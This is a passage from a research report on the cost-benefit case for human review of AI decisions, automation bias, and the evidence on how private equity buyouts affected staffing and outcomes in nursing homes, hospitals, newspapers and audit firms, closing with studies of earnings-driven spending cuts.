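| Careful reviewer, AI wrong in 5% of cases | 30 of 50 | $15,000 | $3,800 | $10,000 | +$1,200 |
| Careful reviewer, AI wrong in 1% | 6 of 10 | $3,000 | $3,960 | $10,000 | −$10,960 |
| Careful reviewer, AI wrong in 1%, each error costs $5,000 | 6 of 10 | $30,000 | $3,960 | $10,000 | +$16,040 |
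| Hurried reviewer, AI wrong in 5% | 3 of 50 | $1,500 | $380 | $1,000 | +$120 |

If the more accurate AI is used and each error costs $500, review would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free, because wrongly changing some of the 990 correct decisions costs more than catching six errors saves. If each error costs $5,000, the same reviewer is well worth paying. A more accurate AI is therefore not enough to justify dismissing reviewers.

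With the less accurate AI, the careful reviewer must catch at least 55% of errors to be worth the cost. Beck's participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers, and at that rate review would gain $6,700 per 1,000 decisions. They caught 31% of errors of interpretation, a rate at which review would lose $6,050 per 1,000 decisions.

All these figures include the full harm of an error, whoever suffers it. If the insurer bears only $100 of the $500 harm from each error but the full cost of wrong changes, the careful reviewer costs it $10,800 per 1,000 decisions and the hurried one $1,080. An insurer that must have a person sign every decision would save $9,720 by choosing the hurried reviewer, but that choice would let 27 more errors through.

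Agarwal and colleagues make a similar calculation from their radiologists' actual results. They price a reading at $10 and assume a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding. If a missed finding costs society less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At much higher costs, people should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

Deployers can also save money by sending reviewers only the cases that software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food assistance programme. Its basic assumption is that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so together they fix 64%. If either figure falls to 60%, they fix only 48%, so hurrying reviewers can do as much damage as buying worse software. In both cases, 17 jurisdictions meet the target for payment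 errors if people check only flagged cases, and 24 or 25 meet it if people also continue ordinary review of other cases.

An AI system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other to make the results 76% reliable. A manager who chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with the system that needs about a third more review.

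### Experiments and real workplaces

Laboratory volunteers differ from employees in ways that could make automation bias look stronger or weaker. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Professionals who care about their patients may well do better than these workers, but a claims reviewer with a daily quota has a similar incentive to finish quickly.

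None of these experiments exposed participants to a manager who disliked overrides, a quota that rose after a takeover or the risk of losing their job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which employers control and most experiments leave out. Sessions are also short, so they reveal little about how people check the same system after months of use. The MASAI trial took place in working clinics, but with 16 mostly very experienced radiologists who knew which scans belonged to the AI group. It shows what a carefully run public programme achieved with fewer readings, but it did not test shortening the time for each reading, which a company could also do to save more.

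The closest evidence on everyday work comes from a field study without random assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, covering more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. During the study, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patients' death rate did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree with it. The death rate cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct, because a patient with a falsely reported clot would usually receive unnecessary blood thinners and survive.

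## Studies of private equity purchases of nursing homes and hospitals

American health care offers the most detailed evidence on what happens after a PE fund buys a company. Hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must report staff hours and wages to the government every year, and Medicare's claims records show which patients had complications or died. Researchers can use these data to see whether new owners cut staff, which jobs they cut and how patients fared. Most of the data predate current AI, and the researchers did not look at whether anyone was checking a machine's work.

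### Nursing homes

Private equity firms owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) estimates that private equity ownership raises the mortality of Medicare patients in these facilities by 11%.

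Two kinds of selection could have distorted this result. Funds choose which homes to buy, and the study used a difference-in-differences design to address this. Patients and their families also choose homes, and PE-owned homes ended up with lower-risk patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made these homes look safer than they were.

Gupta and colleagues used distance as an instrumental variable to correct for patients' choices, as did the earlier study *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality*. In an invented example, 60% of patients who live close to a PE-owned home enter one, compared with 20% of similar patients who live further away. If 15.6% of the nearby patients die and 15.0% of the distant ones, the gap is 0.6 percentage points. Distance changed the type of home for 40 in every 100 patients, so those 40 must account for the whole gap. The estimated effect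 on them is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 percentage points, a tenth of the 15% death rate.

The method therefore provides little evidence about patients who would have entered the same home wherever they lived. Gupta and colleagues call their estimate a "local average treatment effect" and conclude that PE ownership harms a subset of patients. Better Care Playbook's *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, which summarises an earlier draft, describes these patients as older residents with fewer illnesses. The draft covered more than 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 bought by PE funds. Its estimate of the rise in mortality was 10%, counting deaths during the stay and the 90 days after.

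Many nursing homes in the data were already for-profit, so the researchers could compare PE with ordinary for-profit ownership, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021). Funds bought both independent homes and chains, which let the researchers separate the effect of PE from that of joining a chain. The profit motive alone is therefore unlikely to explain the extra deaths. The debt, the planned sale and the closer supervision that come with a buyout all remain possible causes.

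Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the rise in mortality to declines in nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and patients' well-being. The staffing cuts in the draft were small. CBS News reports that nursing assistants' hours typically fell by 3% and overall staffing by 1.4%. It also reports that the researchers were sceptical of the mortality figure at first because it was so large. Patients also became 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous for older people, and the bill per stay rose by 19%. Either small cuts in nursing assistants' hours matter a great deal, or the new owners did much of the harm in ways that staffing figures don't measure.

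### Infections, falls and emergency deaths in hospitals

Private equity funds owned at least 386 American hospitals in November 2023, about 9% of all private ones, according to *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025). *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compares 51 hospitals that funds bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 other hospitals. The study matched each purchased hospital with up to eight others that had the same ownership type, teaching status and region and a similar number of beds. It used 4.8 million Medicare hospital stays to compare how the two groups changed from up to three years before a purchase to up to three years after it.

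The researchers counted adverse events that Medicare considers preventable, such as falls, severe bedsores and certain infections caught in hospital. Hospitals cannot raise their payments by recording these events and may lose money if they have many, so a new owner has no reason to exaggerate them. After a purchase, the rate rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the comparison hospitals, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 7.2. This is a 25.4% increase from about 18 per 10,000, or one extra event per 2,200 stays.

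Falls rose by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that run into a large vein, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. This implies roughly 64% more infections per line. Infections after surgery doubled, but too few patients had the relevant operations for a firm conclusion.

The share of patients who died in hospital fell by 0.2 percentage points, from 3.5%. Kannan and colleagues doubt that care improved. The hospitals' Medicare patients had become a little younger and less likely to be poor, and the hospitals transferred 12.2% more of them to other hospitals. Transferring the sickest patients can reduce the number of deaths a hospital records. By 30 days after discharge, the difference in mortality was no longer statistically significant.

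*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (2025), a further study by Kannan and four colleagues, compares 49 acquired hospitals with 293 others. The acquired group covered 1,007,529 emergency visits and 121,080 intensive care stays, according to HealthDay's *Drop in Hospital Salaries, Staffing Reported After Private Equity Acquisitions* (2025). Relative to the comparison group, the acquired hospitals reduced their total number of full-time employees by 11.6% and their salary spending by 16.6%. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that salary spending per bed-day fell by 18.2% in emergency departments and 15.9% in intensive care.

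Emergency departments at the acquired hospitals recorded seven additional deaths per 10,000 visits, a 13.4% rise from 52. This increase is relative to comparison hospitals, where deaths fell, according to Medical Economics' *Study*, so part of it is an improvement that the acquired hospitals missed. Mortality in intensive care did not change significantly despite a similar cut in pay. The cut may still have caused harm, because these units also shortened stays and transferred more patients, particularly sicker ones.

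Kannan and colleagues think the staff cuts probably caused the rise in emergency room deaths. Their study design cannot confirm this, because a buyout changes many things at once. They also did not compare PE with other buyers, and a hospital may have a few bad years after any takeover. It is less likely that the hospitals were already failing. Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, cites an earlier finding by the same group that funds tend to buy hospitals in better financial health.

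### Clinicians return, administrators do not

Gao, Sevilir and Kim (2023), in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, reach a more favourable conclusion, that private equity funds make hospitals more efficient without significantly compromising the quality of care. They studied hospital takeovers from 2001 to 2018, in which private equity buyers acquired 419 hospitals and other for-profit companies acquired 191. They matched hospitals from both groups with similar ones that had not been acquired, and followed them for up to eight years after the takeover.

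Core workers in this study are physicians, nurses and pharmacists. The table shows the change in staff relative to the matched hospitals.

| Buyer and type of staff | Years 0 to 4 | Years 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| PE: core workers | −16% | −1% (not significant) |
| PE: administrative workers | −17% | −20% |
| Other for-profit company: core workers | −29% | −36% |
| Other for-profit company: administrative workers | −3% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |

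The percentages are changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls, so a change of −36% on this scale is a fall of about 30%. PE buyers cut both clinicians and administrators at first, but only clinician numbers later recovered. Other for-profit buyers cut clinicians more deeply and for longer. Evidently, buyers can make deep cuts in medical staff without planning to sell the hospital within a few years.

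The lasting administrative cuts were largest at formerly nonprofit hospitals, at 33%, compared with a statistically insignificant 10% at those already for-profit. Gao and colleagues see this as the removal of waste, much as Jensen's theory would predict. To test whether the funds caused the cuts, they looked at states that relaxed limits on corporate control of medical practice, which made PE purchases more likely. Administrative staff at hospitals in those states then fell by about 9%, while core staff did not.

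Patients became less satisfied after PE purchases, giving lower scores for communication with nurses and doctors and for how quickly they got help. BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) describes separate research with a similar result, with the gap widening each year after the purchase. Gao and colleagues suggest that the loss of administrative staff may be responsible. But satisfaction fell by a similar amount in the first years after takeovers by non-PE companies, which brought no measurable cut in administrative staff. Gao and colleagues also mention the disruption of a takeover, which fits both cases better.

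They found no significant increase in deaths or readmissions within 30 days among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Some other studies also find no harm, or even a benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 21 million Medicare patients with five conditions. According to its abstract, 30-day mortality after private equity purchases was 1.4 percentage points lower among heart attack patients and did not change significantly for the other four conditions. Jiao compared births among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, at 66 acquired hospitals and 290 others, and found no change in severe complications or in caesareans among low-risk mothers.

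The most recent study, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026), concerns family doctors. It compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors' practices were bought by private equity funds between 2016 and 2022 with 121,939 similar patients of other doctors. It found no measurable change in hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent. The estimate was a rise of 0.2%, within a range from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%. Emergency visits fell by 1.36%, though this result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

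### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less about deaths than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues tested mortality on only 175 to 199 observations, each a three-year average for one hospital. One version of their pneumonia test estimates a rise of 0.67 percentage points in the death rate. Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7, which would be 14% of the average death rate for pneumonia. A test this imprecise could easily miss a proportional increase as large as the 13.4% that Kannan's group found in emergency departments. The two groups also counted different deaths, since many people who die in an emergency department never reach a ward.

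The staffing results depend on how long researchers follow hospitals after a purchase. Kannan and colleagues' study of adverse events stops after three years, but clinician numbers in Gao's data recover only from the fifth year. Both groups find fewer employees at acquired hospitals in the early years, 6% fewer in Gao's sample and 11.6% fewer in Kannan's. Patients admitted in those years do not benefit from the later recovery. Dixit and colleagues followed patients for only 18 months after a purchase and warn that harm may appear later, as funds pursue their returns.

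The one direct contradiction concerns infections during hospital stays. Gao and colleagues say they also checked complications and infections during these stays and found no difference, while Kannan and colleagues found a clear rise in infections from central lines. Gao's group did not publish those estimates, so readers cannot tell whether they rule out the increase or are too imprecise to detect it. Kannan's evidence on this point deserves more weight because it comes from individual patients' records and has a stated margin of error.

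The groups also define their samples differently. Kannan and colleagues leave out the 2006 buyout of the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA), a large hospital chain, because it came before their data begin and because they consider it atypical. Gao and colleagues count a purchase as PE whether a fund buys directly or through a hospital company it already owns, but they drop every hospital that changed hands twice within five years. If fast resale makes owners careless, their sample lacks the hospitals where the effect should be strongest.

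A change in the mix of patients can be mistaken for a change in the quality of care. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the lower heart attack mortality in Cerullo's study could come from hospitals admitting healthier patients. In Jiao's study, the acquired hospitals' share of Medicaid births in their area fell by 12%, with no visible effect on quality. The fall was larger in states where Medicaid pays little compared with private insurers. Gao and colleagues, however, found no shift towards younger or wealthier patients among people with private insurance.

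Some of the variation is probably real. Gao and colleagues note that nursing home residents are over 80 on average, tend to choose a home close by and often know little about its quality. A fund can cut their care without losing customers. Hospital patients are younger and can more easily go elsewhere. This fits Hart and colleagues' prediction that cost-cutting does the most damage where customers cannot judge what they get. Funds can also make money without cutting anything. Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which PE-owned primary care practices negotiated prices 8% higher than independent practices did, which may be one reason Dixit and colleagues found no harm to patients' health.

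Debt may matter more than the type of owner. In a 2022 study cited by Gao and colleagues, Morris, Phalippou and Wu link aggressive cost-cutting in care homes to high borrowing, including at homes not owned by private equity firms.

### First purchase and resale

Studies that treat all private equity ownership alike combine hospitals that funds bought from owners outside private equity with hospitals they bought from other funds. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* (Kannan and Song, 2025) separates the two. Across 242 first purchases, those from owners outside private equity, spending fell by an average of $305 per bed-day, which was not statistically significant. Without the hospitals in the HCA deal, the fall was $586 and statistically significant, so including a single large deal can hide cuts that are typical elsewhere.

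They then compared 18 hospitals that a fund sold to another PE firm with 18 that a fund sold to an ordinary for-profit company. Spending at the hospitals with a second PE owner rose by $316 per bed-day relative to the others, and their operating margin fell by 8.4 percentage points. Kannan and Song infer that the second fund often reversed some of the first one's cuts. But Gao's figures show that other for-profit buyers cut clinicians deeply, so part of the gap may come from cuts at the 18 hospitals that ordinary companies bought.

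If second owners do restore spending, they resemble the informed buyer in the earlier worked example. Such a buyer should also have paid less for the hospital, but the study has no data on purchase prices. It also does not cover patients. The extra money may have gone to rent or administration instead of nurses. With 36 hospitals, a few unusual ones could have produced the result.

Resale may also help explain why clinicians return. Gao and colleagues keep resold hospitals in their sample if the second takeover came more than five years after the first, so some of the recovery in years five to eight may have happened under a new owner rather than the original fund. They do not separate the two cases.

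Most of the cuts come in the first years after the purchase, and the number of clinicians recovers around the time when many funds are preparing to sell. This fits poorly with the idea that funds cut staff just before a sale. Falls and infections follow within days of poor care, long before the fund sells, and Medicare may reduce its payments because of them. A fund that cut nurses was therefore not relying on the harm appearing after the sale. More likely, patients bore most of the harm, or the debt left the hospital little choice. Administrative cuts, however, deepen over time, as they would if the fund wanted higher earnings at the sale.

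### Where a person who checks a machine would be counted

These studies cover nurses, doctors and office staff, not people who review automated decisions, so applying them to AI requires guessing which group reviewers resemble. The guess matters because the number of clinicians at PE-owned hospitals recovered but the number of administrators did not.

Gao and colleagues take their categories from the hospitals' reports to Medicare. Core workers include physicians with administrative duties and nursing administration, as well as staff who treat patients. Administrative workers are those whom the hospital reports under "Administrative & General", including contractors. The reports have no line for checking software. The following classification is therefore an inference from the job categories, not a finding of any study:

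- A radiologist who confirms an AI's reading of a scan would count as core.
- A senior nurse who audits automated warnings about deteriorating patients would probably count as core, under nursing administration.
- An office employee who corrects bills that software has drafted, or checks an automated schedule, would probably count as administrative.
- A compliance officer who samples the system's past decisions would probably count as administrative.

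On this reading, a fund would be more likely to make lasting cuts to office and compliance staff than to radiologists or nurses. Office and compliance staff include people who look for patterns of error across many cases, which a clinician treating one patient may not see.

However, clinicians may be protected because facilities need them to operate, rather than because of their job titles. A hospital cannot treat patients or bill for treatment without doctors and nurses, and some facilities must also meet minimum staffing rules. A physician who reviews denials for an insurer has the same training but brings in no revenue, so the insurer's owner may see that physician as more like an administrator. A radiologist whose signature the hospital needs before it can bill is safer, but the owner can still raise the radiologist's daily quota, and Medicare's reports of paid hours would not show the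 increase.

The size of the harm in these studies also does not apply to cuts in human review of AI. Zirui Song, the senior researcher on the study of emergency departments, told Miller that cutting staff there often means cutting the capacity to take care of people. But an AI system keeps producing decisions when its reviewer leaves, and the MASAI trial found that breast screening could drop many of its human readings without missing more cancers.

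The hospital studies make it plausible that a new owner will cut jobs that bring in no revenue and not restore them. A more direct test would compare the number of reviewers, the time they spend on each case and the errors they catch before and after a purchase, for example at PE-backed radiology groups that use AI.

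## Studies of buyouts in newspapers, accounting and other services

Hospital reports show how many nurses and office employees a new owner dismissed, but not whether software took over their work. Swedish registers don't record software use either, but they list each worker's occupation, so researchers can check whether the people who lose their jobs after a buyout are the ones a machine could most easily replace.

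### Routine jobs after Swedish buyouts

Olsson and Tåg (2017), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, studied 239 Swedish buyouts from 2002 to 2008. They matched each target company with a similar company that had not been bought, and followed everyone who had worked at either company in the year before the buyout was announced. The registers they used cover all residents, so people stayed in the data for four years even if they left the company. They measured whether each person registered as unemployed for at least one day in a year.

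On average, the buyouts made no difference. The table splits the result by job type and company type. A company counts as less productive if its value added per employee was below its industry's median.

| Workers | All companies | Less productive companies | More productive companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs | +1.3 percentage points (weak evidence) | +10.2 points | No change |
| Jobs that could move abroad | No change | +8.6 points | No change |
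| Non-routine jobs | No change | No significant change | No change |

Both increases at less productive companies were nearly a doubling. For comparison, the financial crisis raised unemployment among routine workers at such companies by 6.7 points between 2007 and 2009. Most people who became unemployed after a buyout found new work within a year, but the routine workers' average income fell by about 13%.

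Olsson and Tåg build on Jensen's theory and propose that managers put off unpopular decisions, such as automating a department or moving it abroad, until a buyout ends the delay. The losses fell on replaceable workers at companies that had dropped behind their competitors, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

Company accounts provide some further support. At the less productive targets, an accounting category that includes software grew almost sixteenfold within four years, and value added per employee rose by 88%. Olsson and Tåg also tested a rival explanation, that new owners bargain harder with trade unions. They found little sign of it, since workers in industries with combative unions fared no worse than others.

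However, Olsson and Tåg did not observe machines taking over jobs. They advise caution about the company-level results because the accounting category includes intellectual property besides software, and because acquired companies dropped out of the data more often than the rest. The less productive targets also closed more of their sites than comparable companies did. Closures could explain some of the layoffs, although there is no obvious reason they would spare non-routine workers.

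The study covers people who did a task before it was automated, not those who check the machine's work afterwards, so it is most relevant to a fund that introduces AI after buying a company. It suggests that a buyout can speed up the replacement of the employees who made the decisions, if the company was slow to automate, but it does not measure how many people stayed on to check the results. A claims reviewer who compares dates and codes with a form does routine work, so the next round of automation would probably threaten that job too. A reviewer who investigates disputed cases might be less exposed.

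### Editors and reporters

Newspaper editors review what reporters write and can change it or stop it before publication. Ewens, Gupta and Howell found in *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (2022) that private equity funds owned about 5% of American daily newspapers in 2002 and 23% in 2019. Their sample of 1,610 newspapers includes 262 that a fund owned at some point. Relative to other newspapers, those that funds bought lost 8.9% of their editors and 7.3% of their reporters, though the evidence on reporters is statistically weaker. The number of interns and freelancers, who cost less, did not change.

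The newspapers had fewer editors, but they also published 16.7% fewer articles. If both estimates are right, they had about 9% more editors per article than before, so each article did not necessarily get less editing. The newspapers may have saved money by publishing fewer articles that needed checking. The number of articles on local government fell by 23%. The number on national politics did not change significantly, so its share of the paper grew only because other coverage shrank. Ewens and colleagues did not count factual errors, so we cannot tell from their results whether the remaining articles became less reliable.

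The loss of coverage also affected residents' involvement in politics. In counties with a PE-owned paper, votes cast in council elections fell by 0.82 percentage points as a share of the population, from an average of about 9%. The share of people with no opinion of their representative in Congress rose by two percentage points, while opinions of the president, whom national media cover, did not change. A fund that buys a newspaper bears no loss when fewer residents vote.

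Readers can see what a newspaper prints more easily than what it leaves out, and this may have influenced the cuts. School coverage is at best weak evidence that this visibility protects quality. It kept its share of the paper, which Ewens and colleagues suggest could reflect strong demand from parents. But the number of articles about schools fell in their main estimate, and they found no clear effect in a year-by-year version of the analysis.

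*The New News Barons* (Peterson and Dunaway, 2023) reports larger staff cuts. It used more than 13,000 pages of media directories to count journalists at 211 major newspapers from 2005 to 2022. Purchases by investment owners, including hedge funds as well as PE firms, reduced the average newsroom by nine reporters and editors, or 14% of its staff. The cuts were concentrated in political and general reporting, which again suggests that investors mainly reduced news gathering rather than checking.

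Newspapers might cut staff after any change of owner, so Ewing (2026), in *Profit Over Public Good*, compares investors with other buyers across 856 ownership changes. Newspapers that investors bought published less about local politics and more about national politics than those with other new owners. Citizens' knowledge and turnout also fell, though not all of Ewing's estimates are large or statistically robust.

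Ewens and colleagues found that when a newspaper moved between a fund and a family, it had more editors under the family. Newspapers owned by listed companies also had more staff than PE-owned ones, but that difference disappeared when the researchers followed individual newspapers through a change of owner. This fits the idea that families tolerate costs that neither funds nor stock-market investors will. But it may have little to do with time horizons, because some families own newspapers for influence or prestige and would accept lower profits for as long as they owned them.

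One benefit was that PE-owned newspapers were much less likely to close. Ewens and colleagues calculate that about 11 more would have closed if they had done so at the same rate as other newspapers. Each closure would have eliminated all of the newspaper's editing jobs. The funds may have kept some newspapers open by cutting costs that a more generous owner would have kept paying until the money ran out.

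### Accountants under new owners

Auditors are paid to check a company's accounts and tell investors whether to trust them. Private equity funds entered American accounting in earnest in 2021 and now own around 24 of the 100 largest firms, according to CFO Brew's *Accounting enters its private equity 'flip' era* (2026). Firms that partners ran for decades may now be sold every three to seven years.

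Most evidence so far concerns growth and prices. Abramova and Barrios (2025), in *Financializing the Professions*, linked more than 3,600 private equity transactions from 1999 to 2024 with data on mergers, jobs and audit fees. Barrios (2026) summarises this research in *How Private Equity Is Quietly Rewriting the Rules of Professions* and reports that employment grew by roughly 40% within two years of a fund's arrival, whereas employment fell at newspapers. But the firms also became much more likely to buy other firms and moved towards tax and consulting work, so the larger workforce does not necessarily mean more people on each audit.

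The clearest result concerns audits of employee benefit plans, where federal rules leave little room to vary the work. For the same auditor and plan, fees rose by 7–12% in the first year after a buyout and by 20–30% within three to four years, relative to similar audits elsewhere. Barrios attributes the increase to market power, because neither the rules nor the clients changed much. Owners who can charge more for the same work have less need to cut it, but the fees don't show whether they also cut it.

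Evidence on audit quality is still scarce. Nykyforovych Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl (2024), in *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?*, proposed a difference-in-differences study of companies whose auditors had accepted PE money. They planned to look for signs of lenient auditing, such as clients whose earnings just reach a target, and to measure audit hours if the regulator released the data. At that time, only seven accounting firms had made such deals, and too few years had passed to count accounts that companies later had to correct.

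Without such results, regulators disagree about the danger. George Botic, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, warned in *Audit Quality in a Changing World* (2025) that a focus on profit can lead over time to smaller audit teams and less use of specialists. Bloomberg Tax's *Private Equity Deals Leave State Accounting Boards on Sidelines* quotes a member of Virginia's accounting board who had not seen private equity ownership harm an audit. It also quotes a letter from Washington State's board that describes an "inherent conflict" between investors' aims and professional independence.

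Botic also quotes a 2003 speech by Arthur Wyatt, a prominent figure in accounting, about the years before the energy company Enron collapsed. Wyatt said that auditors protected their revenue by taking on more risk and scaling back long-standing procedures. Partners, not outside investors, owned the big audit firms in those years, and their long careers in the partnership evidently did not stop them from scaling back those procedures.

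The new ownership structure may nevertheless make such cuts more attractive. American rules require certified accountants to hold a majority of an audit practice, so these deals split the firm in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the fund buys part of a separate company that does everything else. According to *Audit Quality*, by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), this arrangement typically protects the fund from liability for failed audits. A service contract between the two companies can guarantee the auditors enough staff and protect their budgets from interference, but only if it includes those terms.

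One reason for optimism, according to IFAC, is that a fund that plans to sell has to think about what the next buyer wants, and a damaged reputation would lower the price. As in the earlier worked example, this incentive protects audit quality only if the buyer can tell a careful audit from a hurried one before a client's accounts turn out to be wrong.

### Why average job losses reveal little

Research on buyouts in the wider economy finds smaller effects. Isen, Richmond and colleagues (2025), in *Buyouts with Payouts*, used American tax records and found that employment and earnings fell but recovered within a decade. The effects were small at most for the vast majority of employees. Older workers, higher earners and managers suffered large and lasting losses, but much of these losses fell on people who had owned part of the company and received very large payments when they sold.

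Herkenhoff, Lerner and colleagues (2025) found in *Private Equity and Workers* that funds shrink less productive plants and move well-paid workers to more productive ones. They interpret this as better management rather than an abuse of power over workers. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank critical of private equity, responds in *Private Equity and Workers* that the results still confirm higher unemployment and lower wages for workers the new owners let go. The two readings are compatible, since a company can become more productive while its former employees are worse off.

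The effects of a buyout also depend on economic conditions and the buyer. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2025), Davis and colleagues found large average gains in productivity. Job growth at the acquired companies was weaker when credit tightened after the deal, which is consistent with debt driving the cuts. It was also weaker when the PE firm had rapidly increased its number of deals, and differences between PE firms persisted over time. What happens to a deployer's reviewers may therefore depend more on which fund buys the company, and when, than on whether a fund buys it.

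None of these averages would show that a company had removed human review. An insurer with 10,000 employees could dismiss all 50 of its claims reviewers and reduce its workforce by only half a per cent. If it hired 50 salespeople in the same year, its total would not change. The Swedish results show that an average of zero can hide large changes, even in a group much larger than a team of reviewers.

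### Cleaner restaurants and safer workplaces

In several industries, quality or safety improved after funds took over. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen studied Florida's health inspection records and found that chain restaurants became cleaner and safer after buyouts. Restaurants run by the chains themselves improved more than those run by franchisees, over whom the new owner has less control. This difference makes it less likely that the chains would have improved without the buyouts.

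Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workplace injury rates fell after private equity (PE) firms bought listed American companies. Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied airports around the world and found that PE ownership brought more passengers and better service. These owners wanted profit as much as the PE firms that bought nursing homes, where Gupta and colleagues estimate that deaths rose.

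Aymeric Bellon found that PE-owned oil and gas producers in the United States polluted less where they faced a high risk of paying for environmental damage, and more where that risk was low. This comparison is especially useful because the type of owner and the industry were the same, so neither can explain the difference by itself.

### Do visibility and liability explain the difference?

The theories of Hart and Shavell suggest that a profit-seeking owner should protect quality if customers or inspectors can see it, so that bad work loses the company business or its licence, or if the owner pays for the harm. The table applies these two conditions to these studies and to some of the health care results.

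| Setting | Can outsiders see quality? | Does the owner pay for harm? | After PE purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene | Yes, through inspections | Partly | Better |
| Airport service | Yes, passengers and airlines notice it | Partly, through lost traffic | Better |
| Injuries at formerly listed companies | Yes, workers notice them | Partly, through compensation | Better |
| Oil and gas, high liability | Only in part | Yes | Less pollution |
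| Oil and gas, low liability | Only in part | Hardly | More pollution |
| Local newspapers | Not what they leave out | No | Less local coverage |
| Nursing homes | Poorly | Rarely in full | More deaths |
| Falls and infections in hospitals | Yes, Medicare records them | Partly, through lower payments | Worse |
| Avoidable admissions from primary care | Poorly | Hardly | No measurable change |

The first seven rows fit, but the entries in the two middle columns are rough judgements, and it is easy to make such judgements agree with known results. Bellon's comparison deserves the most weight because liability varies within one industry. Accounting has no row because nobody yet knows what happened to audit quality. Both conditions look weak there because investors cannot watch an auditor work and the usual deal structure shields the fund.

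Falls and infections in hospitals fit the theory least. The lost Medicare payments may have been smaller than the savings on staff, which would make these results consistent with the theory. But any bad result could be explained that way, so a proper test would have to compare the two amounts. Primary care does not fit either, since patients can hardly tell whether better care would have kept them out of hospital. Higher prices may have made cuts unnecessary in primary care.

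Workplace injuries fit the table, but the two conditions can explain only why new owners did not make safety worse. They don't explain why safety improved, because injuries were just as visible, and compensation just as expensive, before the buyouts. Cohn and colleagues suggest that safety improved because the companies no longer faced the stock market's pressure for short-term results. If they are right, a fund that intends to sell within several years can be a more patient owner than the shareholders it replaces.

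## Corporate governance research on earnings pressure, debt and investor horizons

If workplaces became safer after buyouts because the companies had left the stock market, listed companies may face more pressure to cut protective spending than companies owned by private equity funds. Most studies of this question measure research and development (R&D) spending, which is easy to find in company accounts. A few measure workplace injuries, which are closer to what might happen when a company cuts human review.

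### What managers cut to meet a forecast

Financial analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply when it misses a forecast. When the online marketplace eBay missed by one cent per share at the end of 2004, its share price dropped by 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives at 401 companies what their company might do if it seemed about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut spending on areas such as R&D, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. Only 8% said it might change an accounting assumption, such as one about pensions. One executive explained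 that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot readily challenge ordinary business decisions. Giving claims reviewers less time per case would be one such decision.

The survey does not show that the stock market is to blame. Executives at unlisted companies were at least as willing to cut, at 86%, though only 46 took part. They also cared much more about meeting their loan terms. Only about one in ten executives responded to the survey, and their answers about a hypothetical quarter may not match what they would do in a real one.

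Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compares the behavior of American listed companies whose profits just reached analysts' forecasts with that of companies whose profits just missed. The spending data cover about 1,500 companies from 1990 to 2018.

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in R&D spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
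| Growth in selling, general and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | No clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
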